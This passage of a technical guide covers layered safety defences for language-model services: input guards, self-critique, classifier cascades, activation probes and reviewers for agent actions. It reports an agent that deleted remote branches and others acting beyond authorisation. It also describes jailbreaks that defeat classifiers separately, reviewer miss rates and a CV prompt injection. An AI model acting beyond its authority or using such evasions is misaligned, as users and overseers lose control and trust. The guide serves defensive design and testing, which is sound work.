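where T₁ is the time for a first check on an ordinary processor, T₂ is the time to send the request to an AI chip, and T₃ is the time for a larger model to judge it there. The value of e is 1 if the first check is too uncertain and 0 otherwise. In a live test with 130 requests, 123 finished after the first check, in 38.9 ms on average. The other 7 took 38.9 + 28.8 + 21.8 = 89.5 ms. The mean was 41.6 ms, barely above the time for an easy request, but the 95th percentile was 76.3 ms.

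The larger model needs only 21.8 ms once it has the request, and the first check is no faster. Sending every request straight to the AI chip would take about 51 ms per request, so the first check saves only about 9 ms on average. The better reason to use it is that it keeps 95% of requests off the more expensive chip.

### What blocking early saves

When a guard blocks a request before the model starts, it saves the time for reading and answering. If b is the share of requests that it blocks, the mean total time is

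g + (1 − b)(r + nd)

In the worked example, a guard that blocks 1% of requests reduces the mean delay to just under 5.2 seconds, slightly less than with no guard. The saving is smaller if the target model would have refused the blocked requests anyway. A 30-token refusal takes 0.5 seconds, including the time to read the request, so a guard that stops only such requests would have to block 10% of traffic to save as much time as it adds.

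This explains why Wang and colleagues sometimes measured negative extra delays when they sent attacks to guards that screen requests. The saving is greatest when someone sends thousands of harmful requests. The guard can reject each one in 0.05 seconds, whereas the loop would spend 7 seconds on a full draft, a critique and a short rewrite. Checks during generation fall in between. A check that finds harm in the second 20-token sentence saves most of the remaining 460 tokens, or up to 4.6 seconds.

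The token counts in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* don't seem to include the tokens saved by blocking requests before the model answers. Its perplexity filter refused 43% of ordinary requests to Llama, which should have cut the average output from 504 tokens to about 290. The average rose to 544 instead, so the test probably either ran the model on blocked requests or left those requests out of the average.

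Blocking a harmless request also saves the time needed to answer it, so a guard can look faster by making more mistakes. WildGuard flagged more OR-Bench requests when it ran before the answer than when it ran after it, so some of its speed advantage in the earlier position came from blocking harmless requests.

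## Combining a request guard with checks on the answer

A service that screens requests can also check the answers. How much this helps depends on the rule that combines the two verdicts and on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

### Rules for combining two verdicts

Suppose a guard misses 20% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, while a self-critique misses 30% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless requests. Attacks here are those that the target model would answer harmfully without either check. Assume for now that the checks err independently, so the critique also misses 30% of the attacks that the guard misses.

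If either check can block on its own, an attack gets past both 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, and the service blocks 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98% of harmless requests. If both checks must agree before the service blocks, it blocks only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of harmless requests, but 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of attacks pass, which is more than with either check alone. Requiring agreement therefore makes more sense for actions like suspending an account, where a false positive does serious harm.

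In a cascade, the first check passes suspicious cases to the second, which makes the final decision. With the thresholds unchanged, this gives the same 44% and 0.02%, because the system still blocks only what both checks flag. The developer therefore makes the first check much more sensitive. If the guard now misses 2% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests, the cascade catches nearly as many attacks as the critique alone, with a tenth of the false positives. The developer can then use a stricter critique too, for example one that misses 15% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests.

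| Rule | Attacks that pass | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 20% | 1% |
| Critique alone | 30% | 2% |
| Either may block | 6% | 2.98% |
| Both must agree | 44% | 0.02% |
| Sensitive guard escalates to critique | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| Sensitive guard escalates to strict critique | 16.7% | 1% |

The setup in the last row performs better than the guard alone at the same false positive rate, and it runs the critique on only about a tenth of harmless traffic. The real gain would be smaller, because the harmless requests that the guard escalates are the ones that look harmful, and the critique would probably flag these more often than harmless requests in general.

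The guard's score can also determine how much self-critique to run. A low score might lead to one quick check, a medium score to several, and a very high score to an immediate refusal. The probe in Progressive Self-Reflection similarly predicts how many checks an answer needs. This rule, the probe and the cascade can all miss disguised requests unless every answer gets at least one critique.

These figures count every flag as a block. If the critique triggers a rewrite instead, the either-may-block rule leads to far fewer refusals of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 harmless requests, the guard refuses 100 and the critique flags 198 of the rest. If four in five rewrites still answer the question, about 140 requests are refused instead of 298. But if 5% of the rewrites of harmful drafts are still harmful, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 6% to 6.7%.

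### When both checks make the same mistakes

Two checks rarely err independently. This table uses the original error rates and varies only how much the errors overlap. The middle row is halfway between the other two.

| Overlap in errors | Either may block: attacks passed | Either may block: harmless flagged | Both must agree: attacks passed | Both must agree: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
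| Independent | 6% | 2.98% | 44% | 0.02% |
| Partly shared | 13% | 2.49% | 37% | 0.51% |
| Shared as far as possible | 20% | 2% | 30% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the critique misses every attack that the guard misses. If either can block a request, adding the critique stops no further attacks and raises the share of harmless requests flagged from 1% with the guard alone to 2%.

A guard and a self-critique built on the same model are likely to share errors. Both learned from the same text, so if the model can't read a cipher or is weak in Bengali, neither check will work well on that input. Both also learned the same boundary between harmful and harmless content. If the critique prompt includes the request, a misleading instruction in the request reaches both checks, and an image whose pixels were tuned to mislead the model may affect both through the image encoder they share.

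The critique can also use the draft answer as evidence, which reduces the overlap between the attacks the two checks miss. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same guard caught DrAttack better when checking the answer and LLM-Fuzzer better when checking the request. A developer can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same attacks and comparing the share that both miss with the roughly 6% expected if their misses were independent.

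### From two classifiers to an exchange classifier

The best-documented combined system is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Its first version, announced in February 2025, used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and either could block the exchange. Claude generated training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a list of allowed and disallowed content. The two classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a public test, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

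Further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Some attacks got a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it among innocent material. Others, like the "food flavorings" code, disguised the answer so that the output classifier missed it. An attacker could therefore defeat the two checks one at a time. These attacks also made the model less capable, some much more than others. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

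In Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, Anthropic replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first judges the request alone, then judges the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time with the request as context. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier already worked well in this role.

Paid testers attacked both versions with questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. But the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce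 about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it has the information the separate classifiers lacked.

It also needed 50% more computation than the pair. To reduce this, Anthropic built a cascade in which a model about a third as large screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to a second-stage classifier. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4. Making the second-stage classifier more efficient accounted for a factor of 3, so the rest of the design contributed less than a factor of 2. The small model now used 77% of the remaining computation, so it was the obvious part to replace.

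### The probe and the weighted score

The replacement was a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes activations for every token anyway, and the probe turns them into a score:

z = w · a + b

Here, a is the list of activations from all the model's layers at one token, and w and b are numbers learned in training. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimates that such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

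Training a probe to judge answers as they appear is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Anthropic made two changes:

- It averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag.
- It weighted the error at each position by e^z, using the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as one with a score of −2.

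The probe then receives almost no penalty for treating a harmless opening as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

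final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe puts the probability at 90% and the classifier at 30%, their scores are 2.20 and −0.85. The final score is 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. Unlike counting votes, combining the scores lets a check with a probability near 0% or 100% outweigh one near 50%.

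Averaging the checks' scores works best when the checks make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Anthropic trained all three on the same kind of data, so the training examples don't explain the difference. The probe reads activations instead of text and uses a larger model, and either could be the cause.

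Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already found that a cascade can slightly outperform its strongest classifier. They also attribute the gain to the classifiers making different errors: with a low enough threshold, the weak first stage clears many harmless requests that the strong classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. They warn that the gain may disappear under attack, because an attacker who can reliably get past the first stage never faces the second.

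They calculate the cost of a cascade as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. If the probe costs 0.1% of the target model's computation, the classifier costs 25% and 5.5% of traffic is escalated, the total is about 1.5%.

### What the final system achieved

Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring the traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. Anthropic estimates that using the system to protect Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to computation.

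| System | Computing overhead, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

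The saving in computation is large and well supported. The like-for-like drop in the refusal rate is about a third, from 0.073% with Anthropic's later version of the separate classifiers to 0.05% with the final system. Anthropic's headline figure of an 87% drop compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the original 2025 study. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

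The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between tests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers in the same programme hadn't found one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

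Anthropic also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked. Each added stage is another place where such bugs can occur, so a combined system needs end-to-end testing.

Constitutional Classifiers++ stops an answer without having Claude write another, so its results are evidence for checking the exchange but not for regeneration.

### Google's probes for Gemini

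Google built a similar cascade for requests that could help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations for the request alone. The cascade passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model prompted to give a verdict.

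The main technical problem was long requests. A probe that averages its score over the whole request misses a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This let them train it on short requests alone, avoiding training on long ones, which cost 22 times as much.

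| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long requests missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

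The cascade had a lower error score than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent about 8% of requests to Flash. It beat Flash even at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, presumably with fewer requests escalated. This score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and the uncertainty ranges are wide.

Both stages use Gemini 2.5 Flash, one by reading its activations and the other by prompting it for a verdict, and the table shows that they have clearly different strengths. Two checks on the same model can therefore complement each other, despite the risk of shared errors, if they use it in different ways.

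Unlike Anthropic's, Google's probe can flag a request without consulting the language model. This saves computation, but nothing corrects the probe when it is confident and wrong. When the probe is uncertain, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's score, whereas Anthropic averages the two. Google's system also never checks the answer, so it can't catch harm that appears only there. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

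### Agentic Moderation and rewriting

Some research systems combine a request guard with rewriting of the answer. In *Agentic Moderation*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) added a critique-and-regenerate step to SHIELD, their guard that gives a vision-language model guidance on each request. After the target model writes a draft, a "Reflector" reads the request, the guidance and the draft. It returns "Safe" or describes the problem and a fix. If there is a problem, the target model writes a new draft, for at most two rounds.

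In one example, a picture contains a request for a list of tools for generating fake business transactions. The undefended model describes a fake credit card generator. The Reflector's feedback steers the model towards tools for legitimate software testing, such as invented customer data and simulated payment systems. Blocking the request would rule out this useful partial answer.

The overall results are much weaker. These are the shares of harmful answers to requests sampled from five sets of attacks:

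| Target model | No defence | SHIELD only | Reflector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% | 26% | 26% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% | 64% | 62% | 63% |

Ren and colleagues report in their summary that the method reduces attack success by 7 to 19 percentage points. In their results, attack success fell by 15 and 8 points on the two LLaVA models, did not change on Qwen and rose sharply on Llama. The average over the four models fell only from 52% to 50.5%. On Llama, the share of irrelevant answers fell from 73% to 39%, so the guidance and feedback seem to have helped the model follow requests it had previously misunderstood, including harmful ones.

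Adding the Reflector to SHIELD reduced harmful answers by one to three percentage points. With about 500 requests per model, differences that small could be due to chance. Each part alone also achieved nearly the same result as both together, which suggests they mostly helped with the same requests. If their effects on LLaVA-1.5 had been independent, the combination would have cut harmful answers to about 44%, not 53%.

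The Reflector added about 1.5 seconds per request, and SHIELD added 0.015 seconds. SHIELD's time seems too short to include a call to a large vision-language model, which SHIELD used to classify requests in the team's earlier work. On ordinary image questions, the combination lowered Llama's accuracy by six percentage points and changed the other models' scores by at most two points.

### Combining defences inside the target model

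The arithmetic for two separate checks does not hold when both defences change the target model's behaviour. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested 28 individual and combined defences on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. These included safety instructions, further training, and rewriting or captioning the input. The study left out separate guards and checks on finished answers, so it is only indirect evidence about combining them.

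They asked the model whether it would refuse each request and recorded the probability it gave to refusing. This revealed two effects. A "safety shift" makes the model more likely to refuse everything, as safety instructions and safety training did. "Harmfulness discrimination" widens the gap between harmful and harmless requests, as captioning an image or analysing the user's intention did. Long and colleagues then combined defences with the same effect and defences with different effects. (They call the first kind "inter-mechanism" and the second "intra-mechanism", the reverse of what most readers would expect.)

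These are some of the results for the smaller model. MOSSBench contains harmless requests that look harmful, as well as harmful ones for comparison.

| Defence | *MM-SafetyBench*: harmful refused | *MM-SafetyBench*: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Safety instruction | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Safety training | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
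| Caption added | 9% | 98% | 21% | 98% |
| Instruction and training | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |
| Instruction and caption | 34% | 96% | 53% | 79% |
| Instruction and caption, no image | 96% | 25% | 93% | 16% |

Together, the instruction and the training refused 56% of the harmful requests on *MM-SafetyBench*, compared with the roughly 30% expected if they had acted like two independent checks. On MOSSBench they refused slightly fewer than independence predicts, and the share of harmless requests answered fell to 72% instead of the expected 84%. A developer can't work out the effect of such a combination from its parts and has to test it.

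Long and colleagues conclude that combining defences with different effects gives a better balance, but the results only partly support this. With both an instruction and a caption added, the model refused far more harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench and lost few harmless answers, but on MOSSBench it lost almost a fifth of the harmless answers. SafeDecoding, which changes how the model picks its words, has the same safety-shift effect as an instruction. With these two combined, the model refused 54% of harmful requests on MOSSBench and answered 87% of harmless ones, both higher than with the instruction and caption. With the combination in the bottom row of the table, the model refused nearly everything.

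### What companies deploy

Companies now run several layers of defence, but the published accounts mostly describe blocking, rerouting and monitoring. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines training to refuse, classifiers that watch both requests and outputs, and later analysis of patterns of misuse. When Anthropic reroutes a flagged request, a different model can still answer it. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 has safeguards that aim to block the same risky exchanges, except that they allow some searching for software vulnerabilities. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists training to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity.

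Anthropic also uses a form of self-critique to detect misuse rather than to correct answers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. Following a short added instruction, Claude reports the type of any harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the service has already processed the conversation.

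At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't show how much misuse both checks missed. Self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified, so its errors differ from theirs to some extent.

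A false positive rate of 1% is workable when flags only help to decide which conversations people review. It would be far too high for blocking, since Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged just 0.05% of traffic. Claude also makes the assessment in the same conversation as its answer, and Khullar and colleagues found that models often judge their own work more leniently when they do this. A service that used self-assessment to trigger rewrites would need to hold back the answer until the check finished. It should probably also run the check in a new conversation, which would reduce the saving in computation.

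## Choosing a design for an application and checking that it works

A developer can choose a design by answering six questions in order. If two answers point to different designs, the earlier one takes priority.

1. How bad is one harmful answer? If it could help someone kill many people, block or reroute the whole topic before the target model answers, check the answers to everything else, and accept many wrong refusals. Don't rely on rewriting, because some rewrites will still be harmful.
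2. Must the answer stream? If so, a critique of the full draft is ruled out. Check the request, then each sentence as the model writes it.
3. Can the harm be seen in the request? If it nearly always can, an input guard may be enough. If attackers can disguise it, or the same question has good and bad uses, judge the answer together with the request.
4. Does the system act as well as speak? If so, add a check before every action that could do damage.
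5. Who controls the model's weights (its parameters)? Only a company that runs the model itself can add a probe. A customer using an API can still run a separate guard and send drafts back for critique.
6. What does a wrong refusal cost? The answer sets the threshold and decides whether a flag should lead to a refusal or a rewrite.

On the fifth question, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects developers of agent models to keep working on defences against hidden instructions. It expects companies that deploy agents to isolate them, limit their access and monitor them. A customer can do all three without the model's weights.

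The sixth question has a simple formula. Suppose a harmful answer costs H, a wrong refusal costs C, and the probability that a request will lead to harm is q. Answering has an expected cost of qH and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, so the service should refuse when

q > C / (C + H)

If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold for refusing is a 1% probability of harm, and if it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 20%. If the system rewrites the answer instead, and an unnecessary rewrite is only a tenth as bad for the user as a wrong refusal, the 20% threshold falls to about 2.4%, ignoring rewrites that are still harmful. These thresholds apply to true probabilities, and a guard trained on data that is half harmful will usually give scores that are too high for real traffic.

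For six common applications, the procedure leads to these designs:

| Application | Main checks | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Streamed consumer chat | Request, then each sentence | Stop, then show a checked rewrite |
| Voice assistant | Transcript of the request, then short stretches of the reply | Stop speaking and give a short fixed reply |
| Medical information | Full draft, plus a narrow input guard | One rewrite, checked again |
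| Uploaded images and documents | Every upload, then the full draft | One rewrite, then human review |
| Agent with tools | Each risky action before it runs | Denial with a reason, then a new proposal |
| Overnight reports | Each stage, then the final draft | One rewrite, then human review |

### Streamed consumer chat

A general consumer chat service should run an input guard in parallel with the target model and hold back the first sentence until the guard's verdict arrives. A guard should then check each sentence, with the request as context, before the user sees it. If a sentence fails, the service stops the answer, has the target model write a replacement, and checks the whole replacement. Only users with flagged answers wait for this second answer. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* also recommends output checks such as Llama Guard for consumer products with moderate risk. It tested them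 on finished answers, so a developer would have to test them again on partial ones.

An assistant with a single purpose can use a much stricter input guard. A travel assistant, for example, has no need to answer questions about explosives, however they are worded. Pal and colleagues tested Uber's guard on messages to and from four kinds of assistant, including travel and banking assistants. With a list of what each assistant was for, refined once, the guard blocked 93.5% of the messages outside that purpose. With only a list of forbidden requests, it blocked 14.5%, because no such list can cover everything that is off topic.

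### Voice assistant

Holding back a full draft to check it would leave a caller in silence for several seconds. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes two designs. In a speech-to-speech system, the model handles sound directly and replies faster. In a chained system, the application converts speech to text, runs a text model and converts the answer back to speech, so it can check the text between stages. A bank or clinic should use the chained system. A general assistant should use speech-to-speech and change when some of its checks run.

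In voice applications, the main problem is that the guard can act too late, because the transcript of the user's words may arrive after the model has started to reply, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*. The developer can turn off automatic replies and tell the model to respond only after the guard has checked the transcript. OpenAI also describes the transcript as a rough guide to what the user said, so the guard and the model may process slightly different words.

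By default, OpenAI's software runs any output guards on the transcript of a spoken reply every 100 characters and again at the end. Saying 100 characters takes six or seven seconds, and the model usually generates them much faster, so the guard can often stop the audio before the user hears the harmful part. The user may still hear the opening words.

Passing a text test is weak evidence that a voice assistant is safe. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested audio models as safety judges, notes that text checks can fail because of transcription errors, emphasis or background sounds. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) adds that a listener can't skim, so a spoken reply to someone in distress may have to leave out parts a written one would include. Developers should test with recorded speech and check that when a caller describes an overdose, the assistant tells them early in its reply to get urgent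 help.

### Medical information service

A medical service should rely mainly on a critique-and-regenerate loop. The input guard should block only requests that state an intention to harm someone. For everything else, the target model writes a draft, which is then checked against the policy in a new conversation. If the draft fails, it is rewritten once and checked again. A nurse who would otherwise have to search a handbook can probably accept a wait of several seconds.

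*When LLM Defenses Backfire* recommends conservative methods such as Self-Defend for high-stakes uses. This would be bad advice for a medical service, because Self-Defend greatly reduced accuracy on health questions in the study's own tests, while a self-check on the answer barely changed it. The study didn't test a full loop of self-critique and regeneration on clinical questions, so the developer should test one before launch.

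A safety critique may miss a wrong dose, since a draft with a wrong number can still look responsible. The critic should therefore also receive an approved dosing reference.

### Uploaded images and documents

A service that reads uploads should screen them as well as the user's message. For images, it needs a guard that can read images. For documents, it should extract all the text, including text too small or pale for a person to notice, and pass it to the guard.

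*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) describes a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, when the candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it. A guard that reads only the recruiter's message has nothing to flag. A safety check on the answer would probably pass it too, because "invite to interview" isn't dangerous content and is harmful here only if it is wrong.

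Screening the CV helps, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because attackers can reword the phrases endlessly. He doubts that developers can ever fully prevent such attacks, since a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It is better to make the model quote evidence from the CV for each job requirement. An ordinary program can confirm that the quotations appear in the visible text, and a critic can judge, without seeing the rest of the CV, whether they support the decision.

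David C also favours giving a model that reads someone's material no more privileges than that person has. The model that reads CVs therefore shouldn't be able to send invitations.

### Agent that uses tools

An agent can do harm before it writes an answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of work stored on a server. Critiquing the agent's final message could have made its account of the mistake more honest, but would not have restored the branches.

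A guard on the user's message runs too early to catch instructions hidden in content the agent retrieves later. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The guard checks that request and passes it. The agent then uses a tool to fetch the page, which contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address. The guard has already run, so it doesn't check this instruction before it reaches the model.

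OpenAI's agent software has the same limit. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guards run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guards only for the agent that produces the final output. By default, OpenAI's input guards also run alongside the model and its tool calls, so an action could finish before the verdict arrives. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. A good design has five parts:

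1. Fixed rules outside the model block actions that are never acceptable. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), a program refused to run any tool that writes data until a verification step had succeeded. There were no unauthorised writes in 96 runs, as expected, because the rule makes them impossible.
2. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage.
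3. A separate reviewer judges each action that would leave the sandbox.
4. If the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and proposes another.
5. After repeated denials, the system stops and asks a person.

The fourth part is a critique-and-regenerate loop for actions. In *OSGuard* (2026), the agent revises a blocked action from the same state, which is possible only because the action never ran. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits the number of retries, and when they run out it blocks the action permanently and sends the full history to a person.

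*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. The agent finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the 7 denials and asks the user after the other 3.

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a document can therefore influence the reviewer directly. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

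The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so small a sample of real actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. These miss rates are too high for a reviewer to be the only protection against an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's main database.

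Asking a person to approve everything isn't a reliable safeguard either, although OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends this for every operation through certain external tools, including reads. Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their prompts. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very large. People are more likely to read approval requests if they rarely get them.

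The reviewer should be a single model call. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that a guard built as an agent took about eight times as long per check as a guard model and was much less accurate. Tests of the reviewer should include cases where the agent finds a suspicious instruction and correctly ignores it, because these caused about a quarter of the false alarms in *StepGuard* (2026).

### Overnight report writing

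Nobody is waiting for an overnight report, so the developer has time for thorough checks. The developer should use that time for stricter critics rather than more drafts, because each new draft is another chance for a harmful one to pass. Two critics, one of them a different model from the writer, should judge the report in new conversations, and both should have to approve it. If they still reject it after one rewrite, a person can review it in the morning.

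These systems often pass work from one model to the next, so a problem can spread. When Zhaohui Wang tested a pipeline, contamination by planted material rose from 40% to 75% over its four stages. The service should therefore check each stage's output before the next stage uses it. One method stopped all the contamination between stages, but it relied on clean reference outputs, which a real service wouldn't usually have. The system should also have read-only access to its sources and no way to send the report on its own.

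### The acceptance test

Before launch, the developer needs several test sets:

- ordinary requests sampled from the service's own traffic
- harmless requests that sound alarming, written by people who know the field
- harmful requests, both plain and disguised, in every language and format the service accepts
- attacks spread over several turns
- very long inputs, some harmless and some with a short harmful passage
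- clear cases that every version must get right
- for agents, tool results that contain hidden instructions

Pal and colleagues keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those that test it. They also keep variants of one attack in the same group, since a guard could otherwise pass by recognising an attack already used to develop it. Kramár and colleagues used long, ordinary traffic only in the final test, which showed whether a probe trained on short requests would raise false alarms on long ones.

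The sets of harmless requests need to be large. If a design refuses none of 300 randomly sampled harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no refusals.

To compare designs fairly, the developer adjusts each one's threshold until they all refuse the same share of harmless traffic, then compares attack success rates. Anthropic compared its probes and classifiers this way, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

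Comparisons between guards can be impossible to interpret unless the guards wrongly block the same share of harmless messages. With a list of permitted requests, Uber's guard let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless ones. Adding a list of forbidden requests changed these figures to 2.0% and 8.2%. The second list more than halved the misses, though Pal and colleagues conclude that it adds nothing useful. To settle the question, they would have to make the guard with only the first list stricter until it also blocked 8.2% of harmless messages, then compare the misses.

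When comparing a critique-and-regenerate loop with an input guard, the developer should set both to refuse the same share of harmless requests, rather than to flag the same share, because many flagged drafts still lead to a useful answer. The comparison should also cover the quality of the rewrites, the time to first token and the time taken by the slowest 1% of responses.

The next step is to run the defence on live traffic without letting it block anything. Uber runs a new policy on a sample of traffic while actual decisions still follow the old one. A stronger model then labels examples without access to the guard's verdict. People review the cases where the model and the guard disagree, along with a sample where they agree, since both could be wrong. To test a self-critique loop this way, the service can generate rewrites in the background for reviewers to compare with the original answers.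 An agent's existing approvals must stay in force throughout the trial.

A silent trial can't show how users react to refusals or how attackers adapt. Uber therefore first turns on blocking for a limited share of traffic and keeps the previous policy ready to restore.

### Signs of trouble after launch

| Sign | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The flag rate drifts | New users, a new attack or a change in the product | Label a sample of flagged and unflagged traffic |
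| More rewrites fail the second check | Vague critiques, an unclear policy or a persistent attack | Read the drafts and critiques side by side |
| The slowest responses get slower | Longer conversations, heavier load or more rewrites | Time each stage separately at peak load |
| Failed tool calls or denials increase | An attacker refining an attack, or a broken tool | Review the affected sessions |
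| The target model changes but the guard doesn't | An upgrade without a new test | Repeat the acceptance test |

Pal and colleagues emphasise that a guard's flag rate is not its error rate. The flag rate can stay level while the guard gets worse, if the guard misses more attacks and flags more harmless requests at the same time. Detecting this requires labelled samples.

The share of rewrites that fail the second check is worth monitoring, even if the service correctly refuses them. If it rises from 5% to 20%, the critiques are probably no longer producing safer drafts, and the critic may also be missing some harmful rewrites.

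An upgrade to the target model affects each defence differently. A probe needs retraining because it was trained on the old model's activations. A separate guard works as before, but the new model may understand a cipher or a rare language that the old one couldn't, so attacks that used to fail could now succeed. In a self-critique loop, the writer and the critic change at the same time. Developers who use a model through an API should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, so that they can repeat the tests before upgrading.
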